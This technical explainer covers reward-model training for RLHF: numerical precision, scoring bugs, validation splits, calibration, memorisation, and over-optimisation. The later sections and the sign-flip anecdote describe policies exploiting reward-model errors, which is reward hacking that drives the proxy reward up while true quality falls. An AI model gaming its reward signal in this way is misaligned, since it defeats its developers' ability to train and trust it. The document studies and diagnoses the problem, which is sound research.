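The constant added to the variance to prevent division by zero must be large enough for the number format. The whitening code that Huang and colleagues reproduce adds 10⁻⁸, which rounds to zero in float16, where the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A test should run the code on equal scores, in the precision used for training, and check that every output is zero.

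### Rounding errors and false ties

Most large models run in bfloat16, which has nearly the range of float32 in half the memory but keeps only about two to three decimal digits. These limits follow from the definitions of the formats:

| Format | Largest value | Direct loss overflows below a gap of | Spacing of scores between 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 65,504 | −11.1 | 0.0039 |
| bfloat16 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | −88.7 | 0.03125 |
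| float32 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | −88.7 | 0.0000005 |

The example log in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation contains a score of 3.921875, which is exactly 251/64. Bfloat16 values between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, so the score is consistent with bfloat16, though float16 can also represent it.

Coarse spacing makes close responses tie and can also exaggerate small differences. The close group from the previous section had scores of 6.640, 6.641, 6.642 and 6.643. In bfloat16, the first rounds to 6.625 and the other three to 6.65625. GRPO then gives the first response an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others 0.58. The policy learns to avoid the first response because a rounding boundary falls between its score and the others.

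Adding a constant to every score leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, so scores can settle far from zero, where rounding errors are larger. If a reward model's scores lie around 100, their spacing in bfloat16 is 0.5, and two responses with a true gap of 0.4 may get the same score. Subtracting the mean afterwards does not restore the lost digits. Scores near zero have finer spacing, which is a practical reason for the centring term.

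The calculation should switch to float32 before the linear head and keep it for the scores, the score gap, the loss, the normalisation constants and the advantages. The policy's log-probabilities also need float32 because the KL penalty subtracts one log-probability from another. The code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* converts the network's outputs to float32 before taking the log-softmax. Training also needs a float32 copy of the weights, because bfloat16 values near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart and a typical update of 0.000003 would leave the weight unchanged.

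Using float32 only at the end cannot undo rounding inside the network. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, say that bfloat16 rounding causes differences between the policy during training and the same policy during text generation, and they propose float16 instead. But float16 overflows at much smaller values. In *第一个step后第三阶段loss变为nan*, a GitHub issue about a loss that became NaN after the first step, the suggested fix was to switch from float16 to bfloat16. A developer who moves a reward model to float16 for its extra precision has to repeat the overflow tests.

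### Finite scores from the wrong calculation

A score can be finite and precise but still wrong, most simply because the code read it at the wrong token. Huang and colleagues find the first padding token and read the score at the token before it, which is the last token of the text. For one response, a 1-billion-parameter reward model gave 0.65 at that token, 0.24 one token earlier and −4.87 at the start of the response. All three numbers look plausible, but only 0.65 is a valid score, because the loss trains only the output at the last token of the text.

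If the tokenizer uses the end-of-text token as padding, the same rule stops one place too early and returns 0.24. Huang and colleagues advise against using one token for both purposes, yet EasyDeL's GRPO trainer does so automatically when a reward model's tokenizer has no padding token. This is harmless only if the scoring code finds the end of the response in some other way. Padding on the left also breaks the rule, unless the search starts at the response. To test for these errors, a developer can score each response alone, then in batches padded on the left and on the right. The test should use the largest absolute difference between the scores, because positive and negative differences can cancel in an average.

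The end-of-text token may also be missing. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a Mistral-based reward model whose tokenizer cut off the ends of long sequences and left out the end-of-text token, although its settings specified one. The scoring code should check that the token it reads is the end-of-text token.

Truncation can remove the response. If a long prompt fills the permitted length, the chosen and rejected inputs become identical, so the score gap is zero and the loss for that pair stays at 0.693. Huang and colleagues, whose prompts were Reddit posts, avoided this by dropping the last paragraph of any post that was too long. A test should confirm that the two inputs in every pair differ and that each contains the whole response.

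A wrong chat template is harder to notice. Interconnects ran a model that estimates harmfulness on 985 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen responses had a mean score of 3.61 with the correct template and 2.68 with the wrong one, while agreement with the labels was 45% and 47% respectively. Agreement below 50% is expected from a model that gives harmful answers higher scores. An accuracy check would have missed the shift of 0.9 in the mean score, which is enough to invalidate the normalisation constants. The reliable test is to compare the token sequences that the training code and the scoring code produce for the same pair.

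Loading a checkpoint can replace the trained head with a random one without stopping the program. When a checkpoint has no weights for a layer, Hugging Face's software fills that layer with random values and prints a warning, as a reply in *Model weights warning while loading any model from HuggingFace models* explains. The software can also ignore weights that the checkpoint does contain. RylanSchaeffer reported this for the head of a published reward model in *Some weights of the model checkpoint at Ray2333/GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg were not used*.

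A randomly initialised head can produce scores of about the same size as a trained one. Huang and colleagues initialise the head's weights with a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), where d is the length of the hidden state. If the entries of the hidden state are about 1 in size, the scores are too, much like trained ones. Loading the model twice with different random seeds and comparing the scores shows whether the head is random, because a random head changes with each load. The loading code should also treat missing or unused head weights as an error and check that the head has exactly one output. Interconnects found many published reward models with more than one output, some by design and others by mistake.

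### When training and serving code disagree

Two programs can produce different scores even with the right weights and text. Interconnects investigated a user's report that one model's accuracy was 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0%, depending on whether the batch size was 1, 2 or 3. In one test, five copies of the same input received scores from −1.98 to −2.74. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means a 68% probability of preferring one copy to another. Interconnects attributed the gap to faulty batch processing for DeBERTa, an older type of language model. Another model gave all five copies the same score, −1.1133.

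Changing the batch size can slightly change the scores even when a reward model is correctly implemented. One model, described in Interconnects as strong and correctly implemented, ordered 76.4% of pairs correctly at a batch size of 1 and 77.6% at 20, while the mean gap between the two scores in a pair changed by only 0.01. Such changes in accuracy come from pairs with almost equal scores. A developer can set a tolerance for score changes and require that no pair with a gap well above it changes order.

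Developers have documented similar mismatches on the policy side. *Defeating the trainer-generator* studies a TRL set-up in which one program generates text in bfloat16 and another trains the policy. The mismatch prevented convergence even when the policy only had to learn to end its text immediately. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a thread about the serving engine vLLM, a contributor traced worse training to an update that changed the definition of the returned log-probabilities. An update to serving software is therefore a reason to repeat the comparison, even if the reward model has not changed.

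### The reversed sign

The best-known error of this kind occurred when Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue text with positive sentiment. A change to their policy-training code reversed the sign of the reward. They explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. As a result, the policy was trained towards negative sentiment while the penalty still kept its output close to natural language.

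The first reversal probably applied to the whole reward, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty. In that case, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(−r(x, y)/β), which favours the responses that people like least. In the South African example with β = 1, the probability of the Ramaphosa answer would fall from 0.40 to 0.08 instead of rising to 0.83.

The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low. The policy soon wrote only such continuations, even when the opening text was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account. Both texts suggest a mechanism that would let any labeller stop a training run that had gone wrong, like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production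 line.

Every score in that run could have been finite and accurate, so testing the reward model alone would not have helped. The test has to check the reward used to update the policy. A developer can run a few pairs with an obvious winner through the complete training code and check that the better response receives the larger reward. The developer can also raise a response's probability under the policy while keeping its score fixed, and check that the KL penalty lowers its reward.

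### An order for the checks

No source named here gives a complete sequence of checks, so the following order is a recommendation based on the failures above. It starts with the tests that take the least work, and each step makes the next one easier to interpret.

1. Check the weights after loading and before saving. All of them should be finite, the head should have one output, and the checkpoint should contain every weight the model needs.
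2. Check the loss and the gradient norm before each update. A new head that gives both responses similar scores should start with a loss near 0.69. The norm should be measured before gradient clipping, which can turn an infinite gradient into a NaN.
3. Score a fixed probe set, with dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network during training) disabled. Two runs under the same conditions should agree.
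4. Look for scores that are finite but extreme, and read the responses that received them.
5. Save the model, load it in a new process with the serving code, and compare its probe scores with the recorded ones.

In May 2024 a user of OpenRLHF, an open-source RLHF library, reported that a reward model's loss became NaN after the first training step. A NaN gradient would produce this pattern, because the first batch's loss is finite but the update then makes the weights NaN. Checking that the gradient norm is finite before the update would catch the error before it reaches the weights.

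The probe set can be small, perhaps a hundred responses, but it should include unusual ones. An empty response tests where the score is read and how padding is handled. Very long responses test truncation, and multilingual ones test the tokenizer. The set should also include a phrase repeated hundreds of times and text without spaces, because a badly trained policy may write like this. One policy trained by Huang and colleagues ran whole sentences together into single strings. Ordinary responses, including pairs with an obvious winner, show whether normal behaviour has changed. Several copies of one response, spread over a batch, would reveal the fault reported in Interconnects.

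Extreme scores need a separate check because they can distort a batch while every value remains finite. If one score among 512 is far larger than the rest, whitening gives it about 22.6 and every other response about −0.04, which nearly erases the differences among the other 511. Ordinary data can be used to set a limit. The validation scores of Huang and colleagues' largest models stayed within about four standard deviations of the mean, so a score six standard deviations away should be inspected. It may be correct, since a policy that improves also scores higher, so it should not stop the run as a NaN should.

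### Why a NaN should stop the run

A program that only prints a warning may go on training a ruined policy. In *Unstable PPO training*, a TRL user described a run in which the average ratio between new and old token probabilities, normally close to 1, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁵. The software skipped the batch and then warned that the KL divergence, which cannot be negative, was −5,530. The run finally failed because the logging tool could not plot a range from NaN to NaN.

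Replacing NaN with zero would avoid the crash, but zero is a meaningful score. If raw scores average 6.639 with a standard deviation of 2.161, zero is about three standard deviations below the mean, and if the other scores are all negative, it is the highest score. Suppose three responses to a prompt score −3.4, −3.7 and −4.0, and a fourth gives NaN. Setting the NaN to zero gives the fourth response an RLOO advantage of 3.7 and the others negative advantages. If something about that response caused the NaN, such as being empty, the policy learns to write more like it. By default, PyTorch's `nan_to_num` also replaces positive infinity with the largest finite number, which in float32 is a reward of 3.4 × 10³⁸.

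Leaving out the affected responses is safer, but it hides a pattern if the failures all involve long prompts or a single language. Huang and colleagues give unfinished responses a fixed score, which is different because the developer has chosen the value and knows what triggers it.

Stopping training because of one faulty response can leave an expensive cluster idle. To limit the delay, the program can save the batch, the random seed and the last sound checkpoint. Rerunning the batch then shows whether the fault recurs. If it doesn't, the cause may be a transient hardware error, and training can resume from the checkpoint. Float16 training needs an exception because occasional gradient overflows are normal there. It usually multiplies the loss by a large factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and when a gradient overflows, it skips the update and lowers the factor. A long series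 of skipped updates is still a failure.

When a failed check stops the program, the job scheduler also has to record the job as failed. ChatLearn's *Common Issues*, the help page of another RLHF framework, describes failed jobs that the scheduler listed as successful. The command had piped its output to a logging program, and the scheduler received that program's exit code, which was always 0. Returning the training program's own exit code fixes this, so that no later stage starts from the output of a failed run.

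## What accuracy on held-out prompts measures

A reward model can produce finite, correctly computed scores and still rank the wrong response first. Developers usually test for this by setting aside some preference pairs before training and counting how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. If it does so for 700 of 1,000 held-out pairs, its accuracy is 70%. How informative this figure is depends on how the pairs were selected, how many there are, how often people disagree about them, and which models wrote the responses.

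### How a split leaks

To create a held-out prompt split, the developer randomly assigns each distinct prompt to training or validation, perhaps 90% to training and 10% to validation, before forming the pairs. All pairs from the same prompt are therefore in the same set.

Splitting by pair instead of by prompt leaks information from the training set into the held-out set. Suppose a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, which gives six pairs, and the developer holds out 10% of all pairs at random. For any held-out pair, the chance that the other five are all held out too is one in 100,000. If A–C is held out, the training set contains both "A over B" and "B over C" with probability 81%. A network that has memorised those two results can order A and C correctly without having learned anything about good answers. Pairs of adjacent responses are less affected. B and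 C both lose to A and beat D, so the other pairs don't reveal their order, although the network has still seen both texts.

Splitting a conversation between the training and held-out sets also leaks information, because later prompts include the earlier turns, often with the response the user chose. Each conversation should therefore stay entirely in one set.

Near-duplicate prompts are harder to find. "Who is the South African president?" and "Name South Africa's president" differ as text but ask for the same answer. When building *RMGAP*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou and Li (2026) removed exact duplicates and then compared embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. They kept one prompt from each group with very similar embeddings. A developer can also compare embeddings to keep similar prompts in the same split, though the similarity threshold is a matter of judgement.

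The training and held-out sets can also share annotators. The reward model may then learn that a certain style of prompt goes with a taste for short answers. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore split their data by user when they measured memorisation. This is the right choice for a reward model that will serve new users, but it matters less if the aim is to reproduce the judgements of one fixed labelling team. Even with a split by user, the same prompt can appear in both sets. In the Community dataset, about 2% of conversations start from a pre-written prompt, and several users can receive the same one.

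Public benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. The original Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset overlapped with RewardBench, so reward models trained on it had been trained on some of the test material, and its developers had to release a cleaned version. Verhoeven and colleagues also point to RewardBench 2, whose developers reported a marked drop in performance after filtering out prompts similar to those in fine-tuning datasets. A benchmark score can be treated as a held-out result only if someone has checked the benchmark for overlap with the training data.

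### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the score gap Δ. Held-out log loss also depends on the size of the gap, because it is the pairwise loss, −log σ(Δ), averaged over the validation pairs. If a reward model is well calibrated, people choose the higher-scored response in 80% of the pairs for which the model predicts an 80% chance that they will. To measure calibration, a developer sorts the pairs into bins by predicted probability and takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the share of pairs the model ranks correctly in each bin. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

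Three invented reward models show how far the measures can diverge. Each orders 70% of pairs correctly:

| Gap on correctly ordered pairs | Gap on wrongly ordered pairs | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | 70% | 0.33 | 25 points |
| 0.85 | −0.85 | 70% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 70% | 1.06 | 58 points |

The reward model in the last row is the most dangerous to optimise against because it has the widest score gaps on the pairs it ranks wrongly, which accuracy does not measure. The model in the top row has the lowest loss even though it is poorly calibrated, since it predicts 88% on pairs where it is always right and 55% on pairs where it is always wrong. Perfect calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every response the same score would meet it by predicting 50% for every pair.

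Log loss penalises both wrongly ordered pairs and badly scaled score gaps. As shown earlier, tripling every gap can raise the loss without changing the accuracy. Standardising the scores before policy training would remove that factor of three anyway, so it helps to fit a single multiplier for the scores on part of the validation data and report the loss on the rest with and without it. If the multiplier removes most of the excess loss, the error was mainly in the scale. Reward models trained with a margin or label smoothing usually need this correction because their score gaps are not log-odds.

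All three measures compare two responses to the same prompt, so they cannot detect an arbitrary shift c(x) between prompts.

### How uncertain a measured 70% is

For n independent pairs with true accuracy p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a measured accuracy of 70% on 1,000 pairs, this is about 1.45 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 73%. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs.

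Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, because a reward model that misjudges one response tends to get several of its pairs wrong. If each prompt contributes m pairs and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so the 1,000 pairs are equivalent to 500 independent ones and the interval widens to 4.0 points either way. At a correlation of 1, they would be equivalent to about 167, one per prompt, and the interval would be about 7 points either way. A developer can avoid estimating ρ by using the bootstrap, which draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The spread of the resulting accuracies shows the uncertainty. If each user contributes many prompts, the developer should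 resample users instead of prompts.

Scoring two reward models on the same pairs measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely than their separate intervals suggest, because only pairs on which exactly one model is right affect the difference. Suppose two models score 70% and 72% on 1,000 independent pairs. If only the first is right on 40 pairs and only the second is right on 60, the difference is 2.0 points, with an interval of ±2.0 points. If those counts are 140 and 160, the difference is the same but the interval is ±3.4 points.

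Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy introduces an upward bias that the interval does not cover. If a developer tests ten checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 70% and keeps the best, the measured accuracy of that checkpoint will average about 72% when their errors are independent. Checkpoints from a single run make many of the same errors, which reduces the bias, but the final accuracy should still be measured on pairs that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

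### The ceiling set by disagreement

Even a perfect reward model cannot reach 100% accuracy on human labels when labellers disagree, because it cannot predict which labeller will dissent. If a share m of labellers prefers the more popular response in a pair, a model that always picks that response matches a randomly chosen labeller with probability m.

The agreement rate between labellers gives a range for the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. If each labeller picks the majority response with probability m, two labellers agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally contentious, m would be 0.84 and the ceiling would be 84%. If labellers were instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, they would agree equally often, but the ceiling would be 73%. Every other mixture gives a ceiling between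 these two values, so an accuracy of 72% on such data could be anywhere from 1 to 12 points below the ceiling.

The developer can narrow the range by collecting several labels for each validation pair. These labels show which pairs are contentious, and the developer can then measure accuracy separately on pairs with a clear majority. If accuracy is above the ceiling, the developer has reason to look for a leak. Accuracy can also exceed the ceiling when prompts reveal who the labeller is, since one person's choices may be easier to predict than those of a random member of the group.

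### New prompts and new response models

Even when the training and held-out sets share no prompts, the same language models usually write the responses in both. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied prompts and response models separately to test how much this matters.

They started from UltraFeedback, in which each prompt has four responses drawn from a pool of 17 language models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold reward and supplied all the labels, so human disagreement did not limit accuracy. For training they took 51,200 prompts and two random responses to each. They then built four validation sets:

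- The same prompts with the two remaining responses, from the same pool of models.
- New prompts, with four responses from the same pool.
- The same prompts, with responses from four models outside the pool: Gemma-2-2B-It, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct and Mistral-Instruct-v0.2.
- New prompts, with responses from those four new models.

Hong and colleagues report accuracy for the set with two responses per prompt and Kendall's τ for the others. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, accuracy is therefore (1 + τ)/2, which allows all four results to appear on one scale. These are the converted figures for reward models trained with the plain loss, averaged over four seeds, in per cent:

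| Network | Same prompts, same models | New prompts, same models | Same prompts, new models | New prompts, new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 81.3 | 80.8 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 84.2 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 84.8 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 85.0 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 79.4 |

Changing the prompts shifted accuracy by less than one point, and one network's accuracy rose. Accuracy fell by 3.8 to 6.1 points when different models generated the responses, even on prompts from the training set.

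Part of that drop may come from harder pairs. The original pool ranged from GPT-4 to weak early models such as Alpaca-7B, so their answers were often easy to tell apart. The four new models are all fairly small and may be closer in quality. Training a reward model on the new models' responses and testing it on the same test pairs would separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, but the study did not do this.

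In either case, a split with only new prompts would not have shown the drop, because the responses would still have come from the same distribution. During policy training, the distribution of responses keeps changing. A developer whose data come from several models can at least hold out all the responses from one or two of them.

### Hidden-state norms and the batch penalty

Hong and colleagues attribute the weaker results on unfamiliar data to the hidden states. The score r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y) can be written as

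r(x, y) = ‖η‖ × ‖φ(x, y)‖ × cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between the head's weights and the hidden state. In their reward models, the length of η stayed close to its initial value of 1. The loss could therefore widen the gaps only by moving the two hidden states further apart or by aligning their difference with η. During training, the average distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew, and so did its spread, with a lengthening tail of extreme values. The norms ‖φ(x, y)‖ also covered different ranges in the four validation sets. On this account, an unfamiliar response can get an extreme score because its hidden state is unusually long.

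Their remedy, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, adds the squared mean score of each batch to the loss:

L = −(1/B) Σ log σ(Δ_i) + λ r̄²

Here B is the number of pairs and r̄ is the mean of all 2B scores. With λ = 0.001, the norms varied less and covered similar ranges in all four sets. Accuracy on new prompts and new response models rose by 0.7 points for the smaller Llama network, 1.1 for the larger Llama and 1.2 for the larger Qwen, but by less than 0.1 for the smaller Qwen. On familiar prompts and response models, no network gained more than half a point.

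The paper describes the penalty as pulling back individual scores with a large magnitude, which does not match its formula. The derivative of r̄² with respect to any one score is r̄/B, the same for every response in the batch. Scores of 10 and −10 average zero and incur no penalty, while a batch in which every score is 5 incurs a penalty of 25λ. The formula therefore restrains only a shift shared by the whole batch. Its effect is weak, but the pairwise loss does not counteract it because that loss does not depend on such a shift. Either removing the shift indirectly reduces the spread of norms, or the code differs from the printed formula.

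Results for other losses also fit the hidden-state explanation only in part. A loss that also pushed chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it lowered accuracy in every comparison, as predicted. But dividing each gap by √(r(x, y_w)² + r(x, y_l)²), which should have removed the influence of the norms, gave even lower accuracy. This division also limits the predicted probability to about 80%, even for an obvious choice, because the normalised gap cannot exceed √2.

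Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with RLOO against each of the two 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models, using the prompts from the "new prompts" set. The reward models' accuracy on pairs from those prompts gave little indication of how the gold reward would change during training. The model trained with the plain loss ordered 85.3% of the pairs correctly, but the gold reward stopped improving in the second half of training while the proxy reward kept rising. With the penalised reward model, which ordered 86.0% correctly, the gold reward continued to rise.

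A larger test used 8-billion-parameter reward models and the cleaned Skywork data. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that grades its pairs by difficulty, the penalty at λ = 0.001 raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 52.1% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 85.0%. At λ = 0.01, accuracy was 55.7% on hard pairs and 81.9% on easy pairs. Overall accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of 70%, so it did not show the gain on hard pairs or the loss on easy ones.

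After RLOO training with the λ = 0.001 model, the policy's responses averaged 1,337 in length, compared with 2,180 for the policy trained against the plain reward model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges responses with a correction for length, was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the other policy. The 7% increase reported in the abstract is relative; the absolute gain is 0.6 points. The large change in length is the more convincing result. However, other researchers trained the plain reward model, a published Skywork checkpoint, so differences in training may account for some of the effect.

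### What reward models memorise

The drop on new response models suggests that reward models learn something about who wrote a response. Verhoeven and colleagues tested this more directly with counterfactual memorisation. Their measure is the drop in the average probability given to the human choice when the pair is left out of training:

memorisation = E[σ(Δ) | pair in training] − E[σ(Δ) | pair held out]

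If the models assign a choice an average probability of 90% when trained on it and 40% when not, its memorisation is 0.5. A value near zero can mean that the models predict the choice well in both cases or badly in both, so the two averages also need to be checked separately.

The researchers trained 25 reward models on each of two datasets, PRISM and Community, using a different subset of users for each model. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. PRISM has about 1,400 users and 57,900 pairs, with opening responses from 21 language models. They used the English part of Community, which has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs, with every response from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. To find out which properties of a pair were associated with memorisation, they described each response by 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets'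 own information about users and models. They trained a small network to predict each pair's results from these features and used Shapley values to measure how much each feature contributed to each prediction. In PRISM, the features accounted for 56% of the variance for pairs in training and 52% for held-out pairs, compared with 63% and 38% in Community.

The focus on easy pairs, described earlier, was only one of their findings. The others bear more directly on what held-out accuracy means.

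In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote a response was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward models had learned a ranking of the 21 language models that closely matched the users' own, and they memorised the exceptions. When a usually favoured model lost, they predicted the result poorly unless they had trained on that pair. The learned ranking also helps predict preferences on new prompts if the same 21 models write the responses, so it raises accuracy on held-out prompts. It no longer helps when all the responses come from one policy.

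In Community, which has only one response model, the reward models memorised something about the users. Their predictions for unseen users were much worse in the group with at most a completed secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this. Nearly all of these users came from a second recruitment wave, which made up about 13% of the total, so the reward models may have picked up some trace of how the data were collected. An average over all users would largely hide the problem, which is a reason to report accuracy by group.

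On unseen pairs, the reward models relied heavily on the rule that the longer or more complex response is better. They also generalised easily to pairs where people preferred compliance with the request, but had to memorise pairs where people preferred a refusal. In PRISM, the chosen responses in highly memorised pairs were often very short, sometimes a single word.

A reward model that relies on a shortcut such as length can still have respectable accuracy. Suppose people choose the longer response in 65% of pairs, and the model orders 85% of those pairs correctly but only 42% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but its accuracy is below chance when the shorter response is better. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs won by the longer and the shorter response shows this without any new labels. Pairs that compare a refusal with a compliant answer can be split the same way, by which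 of the two people chose.

These findings are associations, and each held-out average is noisy because it comes from only five models. The networks had only 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted only an added 2% of weights, though a smaller repeat with 3-billion-parameter networks gave strongly correlated results. Verhoeven and colleagues also deliberately trained for three epochs, so a developer who stops after one should see less memorisation. The reliance on length for unseen pairs is more worrying, since stopping early does not obviously prevent it.

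### When a paraphrase changes the ranking

Validation sets normally contain one wording of each prompt, so they cannot show whether rewording a prompt would change the ranking of responses. *RMGAP* tests this with 1,097 groups of four responses that differ in style. For each response, Zhou and Li had a language model write a prompt that the response suits best, then two paraphrases of that prompt. The responses in one group explain armed robbery. A terse, formal one suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, chatty one suits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Because the best response depends on the prompt, a general preference for long or polished answers is much less useful.

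Among the scalar reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy. Its results appear below beside those of a much larger language model that reads all four responses and writes out a ranking:

| | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B, written ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| Best of four responses chosen | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Same ranking for all three wordings | 58.0% | 16.3% |

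The two are indistinguishable by accuracy, but the larger model's rankings are far less stable. Even the scalar reward model changed its ranking of the same four responses in 42% of cases when only the wording of the prompt changed. The table also shows that choosing the best of four responses is much harder than comparing two, because a reward model has to get three comparisons right at once. Accuracy was 70% on pairs but 49% on selection, where guessing would give 25%.

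Requiring identical rankings is strict, since a swap between two nearly equal responses at the bottom counts as much as a new winner. Some paraphrases may have changed the request slightly, although Zhou and Li filtered them for similarity of meaning. Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, so the rates for real users could differ. But a developer can run a milder version of the test on any validation set by paraphrasing the prompts, scoring the same responses again, and counting only the pairs that change order despite a clear gap. Each such reversal means the reward model would reward the policy for the worse response under at least one of the two wordings.

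## Why a reward model that validates well can still fail under optimisation

Held-out accuracy averages a reward model's errors over a fixed set of responses, while best-of-n sampling and policy training favour the responses with the highest scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so choosing by score favours overrated responses as well as good ones.

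### How selection collects errors

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors in a validation set then average zero, and the model orders 75% of random pairs correctly. If a developer draws 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages 2.50, of which 1.25 is true quality and 1.25 is error.

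Gao and colleagues show that under these assumptions, the real share of a high score is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, relate this share to accuracy. They solve their equations numerically, but there is also an exact solution:

real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

At 70% accuracy, 35% of the winner's advantage in score is real. At 80% the share is 65%, and at 90% it is 90%.

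With errors of this kind, stronger selection always improves true quality. They explain why quality rises less than the score does, but not why it would ever fall. A fall requires errors that become more common among the highest scores. Suppose one response in a thousand triggers a fault in the reward model, which gives it a score of 10 although its quality is −3. Only about two in 1,000 validation pairs would contain such a response, and they would lower accuracy by about 0.15 points, far less than the sampling error. Best-of-n sampling finds the fault more often as n grows:

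| n | KL divergence, at most | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Average quality without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 2.62 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 4.16 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 8.01 | −1.05 | 2.29 |

At n = 1,000, the chance of drawing at least one faulty response is 63%, and any such response ranks above the sound ones. Bounding the reward would not help here, because a faulty response would still rank first.

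The KL column uses the best-of-n formula given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n. This is in general an upper bound on the divergence, though Gao and colleagues treat it as exact. If all possible responses are ranked by score, with ties broken at random, each draw corresponds to a uniformly random percentile. The winner's percentile u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, whose divergence from the uniform density is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Each percentile determines a response, but several percentiles can give the same response, and merging them cannot increase the divergence. The bound is nearly exact for long texts, where no single response is likely. For a policy with just two equally likely answers, best-of-16 almost always returns the higher-scoring one, and the divergence is only about log 2, or 0.69 nats.

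### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues used the gold-reward set-up described earlier to measure over-optimisation systematically. They plotted the gold reward R, relative to the starting policy's average, against d, the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain, b describes how quickly it erodes, and each method has its own values for both. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

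The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, so its agreement with the data at large n was a prediction. But both formulas are empirical. The one for reinforcement learning cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, and the researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of the coefficient *a* fitted every size, while *b* fell as the reward model grew. Under the formula, a larger reward model therefore gives a later and higher peak.

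More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same data instead of one did not raise the gold reward, but a single pass over four times as much data raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. Their reward models all came from one family and were trained on the same kind of noise-free labels, which makes such a result more likely.

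Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less. The optimisation method mattered more. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for a comparable gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. This last result may be sensitive to the training settings used in the experiments.

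Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence that the gold score rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for this formula.

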